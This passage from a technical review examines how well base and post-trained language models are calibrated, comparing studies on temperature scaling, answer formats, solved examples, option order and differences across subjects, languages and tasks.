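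The right temperature also varies a good deal between tasks. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) fitted a separate temperature for each of seven tasks to match the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to its base model. The values ranged from 1.25 on a school science test to 3.62 on detecting toxic comments, with 2.27 on MMLU. Within MMLU, a fixed temperature of 2.5 cut the chat model's ECE in abstract algebra from 0.26 to 0.10 but raised it in marketing from 0.06 to 0.18, because the model's confidence in marketing was already about right.

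Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers with the ordinary log loss. They then often use preference training, which raises the probability of answers that people or other models prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. If the loss function alone determined calibration, only preference training should harm it.

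The evidence for this is mixed. He and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not change the confidence of the Mistral 7B model on MMLU and that DPO then raised it sharply, as the theory would suggest. But in a model built on the first Llama, confidence rose at both stages. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama 3.1 8B model on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its ECE was 0.149 after fine-tuning alone and 0.251 after DPO, and it stayed at that level after a further round of reinforcement learning.

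An experiment by He and colleagues suggests why ordinary fine-tuning can harm calibration. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama base model on a toy task in which the question names an English word and the model must pick the option that contains it. The base model got 70% of these questions right. In one version of the training, the loss covered only the opening bracket of the answer, so the model learned to reply with a bracketed letter but was not trained on which letter to choose. Its confidence and ECE on MMLU stayed close to those of the base model prompted with solved examples.

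In another version, the loss covered only the letter. The model soon got every toy question right, but it also became overconfident on MMLU, which was not part of this training. Full confidence was justified on the toy task, so the log loss rewarded it, and the confidence carried over to questions that the model often got wrong. This is compatible with the theory, since a model fine-tuned on easy questions can be perfectly calibrated on those questions without being calibrated on others.

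Preference training on the choice of letter caused the worst overconfidence. When the preferred and rejected replies contained the same letter and differed only in wording ("(A)" against "It's (A)"), DPO left MMLU calibration intact while still raising accuracy on the toy task to 96%. So preference training need not harm calibration, at least in a case this simple.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

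If a base model is calibrated and its post-trained version is not, one can use the base model's probabilities to correct the post-trained model's. This needs no answer key, so it is a practical test of how useful the base model's probabilities are.

Luo, Wang and colleagues choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. They use only the questions on which the two models pick the same option, because when the models disagree, the base model's confidence applies to a different answer. Suppose the models disagree on 30% of questions, and on those the post-trained model is right 50% of the time and the base model 30% of the time. Even if the base model were perfectly calibrated, copying its confidence on every question would leave the post-trained model's average confidence six percentage points below its accuracy.

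With this method, the average ECE of a post-trained Gemma 3 12B model over the MMLU subjects fell from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted to the correct answers did slightly worse, at 0.097, though only a small number of labelled questions per subject were available to fit it. The method also works with a base model other than the one the post-trained model was built from. OpenAI has not released a base model for GPT-4o, so the researchers used three small ones from other companies and reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. The best-calibrated of the three, with an ECE of 0.044, gave the largest reduction, and the worst-calibrated, at 0.095, gave the smallest.

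Leaving out every question on which the base and post-trained models disagree discards a lot of data. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a median disagreement rate of 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Its method keeps those questions but reduces their weight as the probability that several base models assign to the post-trained model's choice falls. Averaged over 12 post-trained models on MedMCQA, ECE was 0.319 uncorrected, 0.067 with the agreement-only method and 0.051 with the weights. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead feeds the post-trained model's answer to the base model and uses the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. Over five datasets, this approach and an approximation that needs less compute reduced ECE by an average of 43% compared with the best earlier methods that need no labels.

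These corrections would fail if the base models' probabilities had little to do with correctness. Their success across several model families is therefore evidence for base-model calibration, and it doesn't depend on the choice of reliability diagram. However, this evidence comes from fairly conventional tests. In the SupportCal experiments on classifying tweets as positive, neutral or negative, both methods left an average ECE of about 0.15 or more. Such corrections inherit the base model's errors, and the line a benchmark draws between "neutral" and "positive" is partly a convention that a model could hardly learn from ordinary text. A single temperature may also be too crude for that task.

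### Whether the model answers with a letter at all

All the measurements so far treat the probability of "B" as the model's confidence in option B. That probability may also reflect how likely the model is to reply with a letter at all.

He et al. separated uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the answer format by comparing two ways of labelling the options. They tested Llama and Llama 2 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured confidence as the answer letter's probability among all tokens in the vocabulary. One format labelled the options "A", "B", "C" and "D". The other labelled them "(A)", "(B)" and so on, and ended the prompt with the opening bracket, so that a letter was almost the only sensible continuation.

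The base models were underconfident on MMLU and had a high ECE when the prompt used plain letters and no solved examples. The four letters together got only a small share of the probability, because the models tended to begin their replies with something else. With five solved examples, the letters' share rose and ECE dropped. The examples had much less effect when the prompt supplied the opening bracket of the answer, because the bracket had already produced most of the increase in the letters' share.

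He and colleagues write the probability of a letter as a product:

$$P(\text{letter}\mid\text{question})=P(\text{letter}\mid\text{question, reply is a letter})\times P(\text{reply is a letter}\mid\text{question})$$

They call uncertainty in the first factor "answer uncertainty" and uncertainty in the second "format uncertainty". Suppose a model would choose B 70% of the time if it had to reply with a letter, but replies with a letter only 40% of the time. Its measured confidence in B is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If B is right on 70% of such questions, the model looks underconfident by 42 percentage points, even though its choice among the options is calibrated.

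Rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to add up to one removes the second factor, the probability that the model answers with a letter at all. Whether a study does this can affect its results more than which model it tests. He et al. assume that the first factor, the model's choice among the letters, is well calibrated in base models, and Llama 2 70B, the largest they tested, fits this assumption best. The post-trained models readily answered with a letter, but they were overconfident in both formats, and solved examples hardly helped.

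### Scoring the text of the options

BIG-Bench's default prompt lists the options without letters, and the model must write out its choice in full. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was poorer in this format. They consider it crucial to show the model the options before it answers, because otherwise its probability is spread over different phrasings of the same answer.

Length causes a similar problem, because each extra word lowers an option's total probability even if the word has no bearing on whether the option is true. If an option has three extra words and the model gives each of them a probability of 50%, the option's total probability is an eighth of what it would have been without them.

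Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, show how much the choice of scoring method can change a conclusion. They compared seven open models with their post-trained versions, using prompts without solved examples, on tests including MMLU, MedMCQA and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. When they scored the full text of each option and used ordinary ECE, post-training appeared to improve calibration for OLMo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU.

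They then switched to option letters and to static calibration error, a measure that covers every option. With these changes, post-training made calibration worse for every model on every test. An intermediate method, which scores each option by its least probable token, showed improvements of 1% to 6% in four cases but no consistent pattern.

Oh and Hwang prefer the letters because the options in a question often share most of their text. One MMLU question offers four masses that differ only in the exponent, so most of each option's score comes from tokens that all four share. This is a good reason to use letters, but the choice limits what the result means. Choosing a letter is close to what post-training teaches a model to do, while continuing a scene is close to what it learned in pretraining. The finding that post-training always harms calibration is therefore well supported for letters,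 but much less so for other ways of measuring a model's confidence.

### The order of the options

Shuffling the answer options changes the probabilities a model assigns to them, so its confidence depends on more than their content. CAPE, a method for correcting overconfidence, uses this effect by presenting the same question to the model with the options in several orders and averaging the results.

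In the SupportCal experiments, Luo, Lin and colleagues rotated the answer options through each position. Averaging over the orders cut the mean ECE of the 12 post-trained models on MedMCQA from 0.319 to 0.180, and that of seven models on MathQA from 0.264 to 0.075. Much of these models' excess confidence therefore depended on the order of the options, and averaging removed it when their answers differed between orders.

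All of these models were post-trained. Base models have low ECE when the answer options are in a fixed order, but this doesn't show whether their confidence on a given question would stay the same if the options were shuffled. A model could assign too much probability to option A on some questions and too little on others, and still be right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

### "None of the above"

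Choosing among visible options requires only comparing them. A model can assign 90% probability to the right answer because the other three are absurd, even if it could not judge whether that answer is true in isolation. To test whether their models could also judge each option on its own, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of every question with "none of the above", which is correct whenever the option it replaced was correct.

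Accuracy on MMLU dropped markedly when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, and calibration for that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it far too rarely. The bias remained with five solved examples, and 20 did not help either. The change makes some questions ambiguous, for instance when several options are partly right and the best one has been removed, but Kadavath and colleagues judged that it makes sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

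The experiment does not show why the examples failed. Five examples are enough to teach a base model to reply with a letter, and they presumably also showed it that "none of the above" is sometimes correct. But to choose this option, a model must first reject all the others, which is harder, and the earlier results do not show that it can. Another possibility is that "none of the above" is correct less often in the exam questions found in training text than it was in this test. A frequency-matching model would then give it too little probability here, even if it was well calibrated on ordinary exams.

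### True or false, one option at a time

Showing a model only one answer is a more direct way to make it judge that answer by itself. Kadavath and colleagues made two versions of each BIG-Bench question, one with the correct answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong option, and asked the model whether the proposed answer was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on this mixture, except that it was overconfident at probabilities near 0 and 1. Its trouble with "none of the above" therefore does not mean that it cannot assess an option by itself.

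In multiple-choice benchmarks, the test writers supply the answers. It is harder for a model to judge answers it generated itself, because its mistakes are likely to be answers to which it assigns high probability.

In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the true-or-false test on their six base models, without solved examples. They proposed each of the four MMLU options in turn, so only a quarter of the proposed answers were true. The four probabilities don't have to add up to one in this format, so a model can overestimate all of them.

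| Base model | ECE, letters | ECE, true or false | Brier, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.180 |

The smaller Gemma model has the lowest ECE of the six, but its Brier score is the same, to three decimals, as that of a predictor that always assigns 25%. Its low ECE is therefore almost no indication of how well it distinguishes true answers from false ones. The larger Gemma model does only slightly better. Llama 3.1 70B is the only clear success, with a low ECE and by far the lowest Brier score. Qwen3 30B's probabilities are much more useful than the smaller Gemma model's, even though its ECE is about six times as high.

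In the same experiment, the researchers asked the models to write down their confidence as a percentage. The base models' ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, and it was at least 0.27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The theory gives no reason to expect these written ratings to be calibrated, because it concerns the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, and a written percentage is just more text. Calibration in a base model therefore has to be measured from its probabilities, since the confidence it writes down is not a reliable guide.

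Post-trained models did worse than base models with all three methods. Moving the same proposed answer from the user's turn of the conversation to the model's own turn also raised their average probability of "true" by 0.16 and their ECE by 0.10. Base models are not trained to take one side of a conversation, so there is less reason to expect this bias in them.

### Do solved examples help?

Kadavath and colleagues found that solved examples in the prompt improve calibration. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, reported something close to the opposite. They tested Llama base models of 7 to 30 billion parameters with between zero and eight examples, and found that the first few usually raised accuracy and calibration error together. ECE tended to come down again only as the number of examples grew. These are some of their results for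 the largest model, with accuracy in brackets:

| Task | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (topics of news stories) | 0.261 (37%) | 0.043 (83%) | 0.049 (82%) | 0.047 (86%) |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.083 (61%) | 0.163 (93%) | 0.112 (96%) | 0.080 (96%) |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.036 (39%) | 0.231 (56%) | 0.206 (65%) | 0.191 (66%) |

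The designs explain much of the disagreement, and they do so differently for each task.

On OpenBookQA, the examples contained written reasoning before each answer, so the model wrote out its own reasoning before it chose. Without examples, it had no reasoning to imitate. Going from zero examples to one therefore added both an example and written reasoning, which the theory predicts can break calibration. With four such examples, the two larger models gave nearly all their answers on this test a confidence above 0.8. The zero-example result is also misleading, because its accuracy of 39% is not far above guessing on four-option questions, and a model that spreads its probability almost evenly automatically gets a low ECE at that accuracy.

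On the sentiment task, which did not involve reasoning, most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. With one example in the prompt, the model was right 93% of the time and had an ECE of 0.163. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of that error, and underconfidence must account for at least 0.09. The prompt did not list the possible labels, and a single example shows only one of them, so the model may well have spread its probability over other kinds of reply.

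A further experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model fits this interpretation. The model had an accuracy of 95% and an ECE of 0.064 with eight different examples, compared with 82% and 0.111 with eight copies of the same example. The examples help by providing information about the task, and repeating one adds very little.

On AGNews, one example in the prompt cut the ECE to a sixth of its value without examples, as Kadavath and colleagues would expect. Without examples, the entropy of the model's prediction averaged 3.9 in natural-log units. The maximum for a choice among the task's four topics is ln 4, or about 1.4, so the model must have given much of its probability to tokens that were not topics. This is the format uncertainty that He and colleagues described, and one example removed most of it.

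He et al. also tested the same family of models on OpenBookQA, but with lettered options and no written reasoning. Across their seven tasks, the base models' ECE clearly tended to be lower with five examples than with none. This comparison makes examples look somewhat better for calibration than they are, because it measures confidence over the whole vocabulary and so counts a low probability of replying with a letter as miscalibration. Zhang et al.'s comparison makes examples look worse than they are on the question-answering tasks, for the reasons above. Their paper is also inconsistent in places. It gives the ECE for SST-2 with one example as 0.163 in one table and 0.339 in another, though both are higher than the ECE without examples.

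Solved examples most plausibly help mainly by showing a base model what sort of reply to give. They improve measured calibration a great deal when the prompt leaves the form of the reply open, and much less when it already includes a list of lettered options and an opening bracket. One or two examples can be too few, particularly if they do not show all the possible labels. Model size may also matter, since the clearest benefit in 2022 was in a 52-billion-parameter model, while Zhang and colleagues' largest model had 30 billion parameters.

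## Differences between subjects, languages and kinds of task

Opposite calibration errors in different subjects can cancel out in a pooled ECE. For example, a model might give 70% confidence on every question and get 55 of 100 law questions and 85 of 100 biology questions right. Its pooled ECE would be zero, although its confidence is off by 15 points in each subject.

Pooling subjects can hide calibration errors, because overconfidence in one subject can cancel underconfidence in another. If the confidence ranges are the same for every subject, the pooled ECE is at most the average of the subjects' ECEs, weighted by their numbers of questions. Splitting a test into subjects can instead exaggerate the errors, because chance raises the ECE measured on a small set of questions. On 100 questions divided equally among ten confidence ranges, a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences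 would have an ECE of about 0.10. The typical error within subjects therefore tends to lie between the pooled ECE and the average of the subjects' separate ECEs.

### Academic subjects

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and used it to check the calibration of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a base model. They gave the model lettered answer options and compared its average confidence with its accuracy in each of the 57 subjects. The two differed by up to 24 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, and by up to 14 points when it contained examples from the same subject.

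The examples also raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects from 0.63 to 0.81. GPT-3 was more confident in the subjects where it was more accurate, but this is closer to discrimination than to calibration, because a model that was exactly 15 points too confident in every subject would still have a correlation of 1.

Chance accounts for some of these gaps. The smallest subjects have 100 test questions, and with that many, a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy typically differs from its average confidence by up to five points. If all 57 subjects were that small, chance alone would produce a largest gap of about 12 points. Many subjects are larger, so 12 points is a high estimate. Chance may still explain much of the 14-point gap, but the 24-point gap is far too large to explain this way.

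A subject's average confidence can also match its average accuracy when the model's high confidences are too high and its low ones too low. For elementary mathematics, Hendrycks and colleagues report a second measure, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.194 without examples in the prompt.

GPT-3 was also notably inaccurate in professional law and on a set of moral scenarios, but low accuracy alone does not mean it was badly calibrated on those subjects.

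The later studies described so far show little about how base models' calibration varies by subject. Kadavath and colleagues pooled the MMLU subjects, and the 2026 comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seems to have had too few questions per subject for a breakdown. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested three small base models on medical questions alone and found them fairly well calibrated. The contrast between abstract algebra and marketing comes from a post-trained model.

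### Difficulty and calibration

Kadavath and colleagues found no trend across BIG-Bench towards worse calibration on tasks with lower accuracy. To compare tasks with different numbers of options, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and perfect answers scored 1. Calibration did vary from task to task, but some of the variation must be noise because the tasks differ in size.

A model can also be well calibrated on misleading questions. The largest model in the 2022 study was well calibrated on TruthfulQA, which draws on common misconceptions, when the prompt showed lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues exempt TruthfulQA from their theory, but the exemption may be unnecessary, at least in that format.

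The results for open questions are less reassuring. In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) mostly used code-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI listed as a base model. They tested it on TriviaQA (quiz questions), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its own answer. The last column shows the Brier score a forecaster would get by always giving the model's overall accuracy as the confidence.

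| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier for a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.8% | 0.038 | 0.159 | 0.193 |
| Natural Questions | 40.5% | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| HotpotQA | 29.8% | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.209 |

On HotpotQA, the model's confidences had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 29.8%, but they still contained information about which answers were right. Removing their calibration error of 0.25 would lower the Brier score by at least 0.0625 (0.25²), to about 0.17, clearly better than the constant forecast.

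The prompt explains part of the variation. On Natural Questions, ECE was 0.117 with two solved examples, 0.244 with eight and 0.134 with 64, so a difference of 0.1 between two question sets could come from the prompt alone. The difference between TriviaQA and HotpotQA is twice that, and it persisted when Si and colleagues used the same Natural Questions examples for both, with ECEs of 0.016 on TriviaQA and 0.241 on HotpotQA. Measuring confidence by the agreement between repeated samples brought the ECEs closer, to 0.119 and 0.207, but HotpotQA's was still higher.

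### Probabilities stated in the prompt

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tests calibration in a different sense, using prompts whose numbers determine the right probabilities. In one prompt, someone takes a marble without looking from a set of 17 red and 99 blue ones, and the text stops just before the colour. A calibrated model should give "red" a probability of about 15% and "blue" about 85%. All the tests above instead compare the model's confidence with its share of correct answers, so the right level of confidence depends on what the model knows.

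A second set of prompts puts the same kind of proportions into short stories, such as lightning striking one tree among 17 spruces and 99 cedars. In a third set, the model has to give a whole number drawn uniformly from a short interval. The researchers tested eight open base models and their post-trained versions. They scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

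| Task | Base models: probability on valid options | Base models: distance | Post-trained versions: distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.30–0.54 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.40–0.55 |
| Stories | 0.42–0.63 | 0.48–0.57 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Uniform numbers | 0.82–0.96 | 0.13–0.21 | 0.22–0.71 |

On the colour problems, no base model beat the crude rule of assigning 100% probability to the more numerous colour, which scores 0.47. Always assigning that colour 70% scores 0.15.

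Much of the base models' error is missing probability. Between them, the two colours got only about a third to a half of the total, and the rest went to other words. This isn't surprising, since one of the prompts ends with "saw it was the color", which could easily continue with "of". For two options, the score works out as the straight-line distance between the model's pair of probabilities and the correct pair. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two colours 0.38 in total, so however it divided that between them, its distance had to be at least

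$$\frac{1-0.38}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.44.$$

Its actual distance was 0.55. A model that divided the same 0.38 in exactly the right proportions would have scored between 0.44 and 0.62, depending on how uneven those proportions were. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well base models weigh one colour against the other.

After the two probabilities were rescaled to add up to one, the base models' distributions over the colours had slightly more entropy than the correct ones, which suggests slight underconfidence. The post-trained versions' distributions all had less entropy than the correct ones.

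The uniform-number task is a better test, because the base models gave nearly all their probability to valid numbers. All eight came closer to the correct distribution than their post-trained versions, even though only the post-trained versions had instructions to match the numbers in the prompt. On average, the base models gave their most likely number a probability of 28%, close to the correct 23%, while the post-trained versions gave theirs 66%. Lovering and colleagues attribute the base models' advantage partly to low probability on the valid options, but their figures for this task show little sign of that.

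Pretraining may also do little to reward a model for giving the correct probabilities for a random draw of marbles. The log loss rewards predicting what a writer puts next, which can differ from the likely result of a fair draw, since a writer who mentions 17 red and 99 blue marbles may be setting up a surprise.

### Sorting requests into categories

Intent classification means sorting requests such as "Set an alarm for 7am" into categories that software can act on. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, measured calibration on 500 requests to a voice assistant, with 60 possible categories. The prompt listed the categories but gave no solved examples. The models answered in free text, and their confidence was the probability of the whole answer. The study includes eight base models that can be compared directly with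 their post-trained versions.

| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Post-trained: accuracy | Post-trained: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.4% | 0.074 | 34.2% | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.6% | 0.098 | 58.0% | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.2% | 0.220 | 65.0% | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 0.173 | 62.4% | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 0.157 | 29.6% | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.4% | 0.380 | 43.8% | 0.448 |
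| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 0.396 | 64.2% | 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65.0% | 0.171 | 62.2% | 0.249 |

Post-training made ECE worse in five pairs and better in three. With 500 requests, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of no more than about 0.05 by chance, so the large improvements for the 3B and 7B Qwen models are unlikely to be luck. They are exceptions to the pattern on MMLU, where base models were better calibrated in every pair.

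The answer format probably contributed. Llama 3.1 8B was right 68.8% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.31 of its ECE of 0.396, and underconfidence must account for the rest. This fits the format uncertainty that He and colleagues found in base models given no solved examples. It is less clear whether format uncertainty also explains the Qwen results. The 7B Qwen base model had a slightly better Brier score than its post-trained version (0.153 against 0.160), despite an ECE more than twice as high.

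Pythia 1.4B had the lowest ECE of any base model in the study, 0.032, but got only 3% of the requests right. For this reason, Ganesh and colleagues warn against treating the best-calibrated model as the best model. They also describe their confidence measure as approximate.

### Languages other than English

The main evidence on languages other than English comes from post-trained models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight models, at least seven of them post-trained, on human translations of MMLU into 14 languages. The solved examples in the prompt were in the same language as the question. Seven of the eight models had a higher ECE outside English. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, ECE was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 in the other languages.

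The sizes of these ECEs are doubtful, however. For any set of answers,

$$\text{Brier} \ge \text{ECE}^2,$$

because the average of the squared errors can't be smaller than the square of the average error. For Mistral in Hindi, the paper reports an ECE of 0.398 and a Brier score of 0.062. The square of 0.398 is 0.158, so the two figures can't both describe the same confidences. Average confidence and accuracy are simpler to interpret. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

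| Language | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | 23.8 points |
| Spanish | 52.0% | 46.1% | 13.6 points |
| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | 5.9 points |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | 5.0 points |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | 3.9 points |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | 2.8 points |

The model was underconfident in German and Japanese. Its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba, but this means little because the model was close to guessing in both. The last column shows a more consistent decline outside English, where the model's confidence was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

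Part of the apparent underconfidence may again be uncertainty about the form of the reply. If the probabilities of the four options added up to one, the highest would be at least 25%. The Japanese average is 24.0%, so some of the probability must have gone to tokens other than the option letters.

Some information about correctness seems to be lost late in the network. Zhou and colleagues applied the model's output step to its earlier layers, which shows what probabilities it would give if processing stopped there. For most languages other than English, layers shortly before the last gave better-calibrated confidences. Averaging the best layers for each language raised Llama's AUROC on MMLU from 0.64 to 0.73. Rescaling the final confidences within each language could not have done this, because it leaves their order unchanged.

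The researchers suspect that English-centred training shapes the last layers at the expense of other languages. Base models should have less of this problem if that training happens mainly in post-training, but they should have it too if it happens in pretraining. Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model in each language would help show which is the case.

### Scarce training text

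The theory gives less reason to expect good calibration on material that is rare in the training text, and the language results seem to support this. Zhou and colleagues compared Llama's results on Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages, with each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages with a larger share tended to have a lower Brier score (rank correlation −0.59) and a higher AUROC (rank correlation 0.66).

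But AUROC does not measure calibration, and the Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly. In the table above, the gap between average confidence and accuracy is largest in Japanese, which is far more common on the web than Yoruba. These post-trained models clearly have less knowledge and weaker discrimination in languages that are scarce on the web, but the effect of scarcity on calibration is less certain.

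A comparison within the Qwen family suggests that pretraining on more languages narrows the calibration gap between English and other languages. Qwen3's ECE was only 0.016 higher outside English than in English, while Qwen2.5's was 0.055 higher. Qwen3's developers pretrained it on text in 119 languages, up from 29 for Qwen2.5, but they also doubled the total amount of text, so the wider range of languages may not be the only cause.

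The numeric prompts provide some evidence about base models. Lovering and colleagues estimated how often each number appears in training text by counting it in Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens. Base models tended to be further from the correct probabilities when the two numbers in a colour problem differed more in frequency, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71.

Part of this correlation may be an artefact of the distance measure. A model that gives most of its probability to other words scores worse on a lopsided split, such as 10 to 1, than on an even one, even if it divides the remaining probability perfectly. Numbers of very different sizes produce lopsided splits, and they may also tend to differ more in frequency.

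### Ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys

Difficulty alone is a poor explanation for these differences in calibration, given the BIG-Bench results. Ambiguity doesn't have to make calibration worse either, because a model can give two answers a probability of 50% each if they fit the question equally well.

Models sometimes confidently answer a question slightly different from the one on the test. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, GPT-3 assigned a 97.5% probability to 23, which is the number of pairs, rather than the correct answer, 46. Hendrycks and colleagues found that many of its other confident mistakes were of this type. Subjects with many questions that invite this mistake would make a model look overconfident even if it knew the material fairly well.

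Categories can overlap in the same way. In the voice-assistant test, the most common mistake for 21 of the 41 models was to label a request to play music as a question about music. Models from many developers made this mistake, which suggests a problem with the categories more than with any one model. Moral questions have a related weakness. MMLU's moral scenarios test whether a model can predict widespread moral intuitions, and a model could be calibrated about one community's judgments but not another's.

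An outright error in the answer key always makes a confident, well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is right on 90% of the questions where it gives its answer a 90% probability, and the key is wrong on 5% of them, its measured accuracy falls to about 86%. Students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, so some errors are likely, but errors would have to be very common to produce gaps of 15 or 20 points between confidence and accuracy in a subject.

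Strict grading of open questions can cause larger errors in measured calibration. Si and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. If exact matching rejects one in five right answers, a model that is right 60% of the time is scored as right 48% of the time. Some question sets allow more ways to phrase an answer than others, so exact matching could contribute to the differences between TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Regrading the same answers by meaning would show how much it contributes.

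### Small samples and unfamiliar formats

Sample size matters most for the MMLU subjects, where chance can produce a gap of several points on a hundred questions. It matters much less for languages. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 questions in each language, and with that many, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points, so the 19-point gap in Japanese needs another explanation.

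An unfamiliar or loosely specified answer format is the best-supported explanation for the worst results from base models. It accounts for most of the error on the colour problems and some of the underconfidence in intent classification. It also fits the improvement in GPT-3's calibration on MMLU when the prompt included solved examples. Where the expected kind of answer was clear, as in the uniform-number task, base models did fairly well on a problem that post-trained models got badly wrong.

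Format can't explain all the differences in calibration. TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions both have short factual answers, but the difference between them remained when the prompts contained the same examples. HotpotQA questions require a model to combine facts before it answers, which may make it harder for the model to predict its own answer. According to the theory, calibration should fail in that case. Strict grading could also explain the difference, and both may contribute.

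To separate real differences between subjects from these effects, researchers would need to test base models on several hundred questions per subject, using the same format and a checked answer key. They would also need to report how much probability the models assign to replies outside the listed options. Without that figure, readers can't distinguish a model's uncertainty about how to reply from its uncertainty about a subject such as law.

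## Open-ended factual answers measured by repeated sampling

An open-ended question has no option letters, so no single token's probability can serve as the model's confidence. A model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If all its replies name Paris but only half start with that word, the probability of "Paris" as the first token is 0.5, which understates the model's confidence in the answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply doesn't solve this, because the product is the probability of only one wording.

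Nakkiran and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a meaning by sampling many replies and counting how many express it. Their measure is essentially the same as the one in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, an earlier study of pretrained and fine-tuned models.

### One question, 50 samples

Take the question "Which river flows through Baghdad?" The prompt first shows five solved examples from the same test. The model then answers 50 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities as they are. The replies might look like this:

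| Reply | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Tigris" | 19 | Tigris |
| "The Tigris" | 9 | Tigris |
| "The Tigris flows through Baghdad." | 7 | Tigris |
| "Euphrates" | 8 | Euphrates |
| "It's the Euphrates." | 4 | Euphrates |
| "The Nile" | 3 | Nile |

A second language model, the post-trained Qwen3 14B, extracts the core answer from each reply and groups the answers that have the same meaning. The groups contain 35, 12 and 3 samples. The largest group is the Tigris, so this is the tested model's answer, with a semantic confidence of 35/50, or 0.7, although its most common wording accounts for only 38% of the samples. The answer counts as correct because it has the same meaning as the reference answer. On mathematics questions, a simple program extracts the final number or formula from both short and step-by-step answers, so no second model is needed.

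Grading by meaning avoids most of the trouble with exact matching, but the result then depends on how the second model groups the answers. The measured confidence is too high if it merges two different answers and too low if it splits one answer in two.

Fifty samples also give only a rough estimate for any one question. If the true probability of the top answer is 0.7, the measured share typically misses it by about 0.065. Most of these errors average out over thousands of questions, but the bias from choosing the larger group does not. When a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the larger group gets 56% of the samples on average, so a perfectly calibrated model would look about six points overconfident on such questions. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, search for likely replies from OLMo and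 Marin checkpoints and add up their probabilities instead of sampling at random.

### The 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four tests. TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge, and SimpleQA's questions were selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. GSM8K consists of school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mostly of competition-level mathematics.

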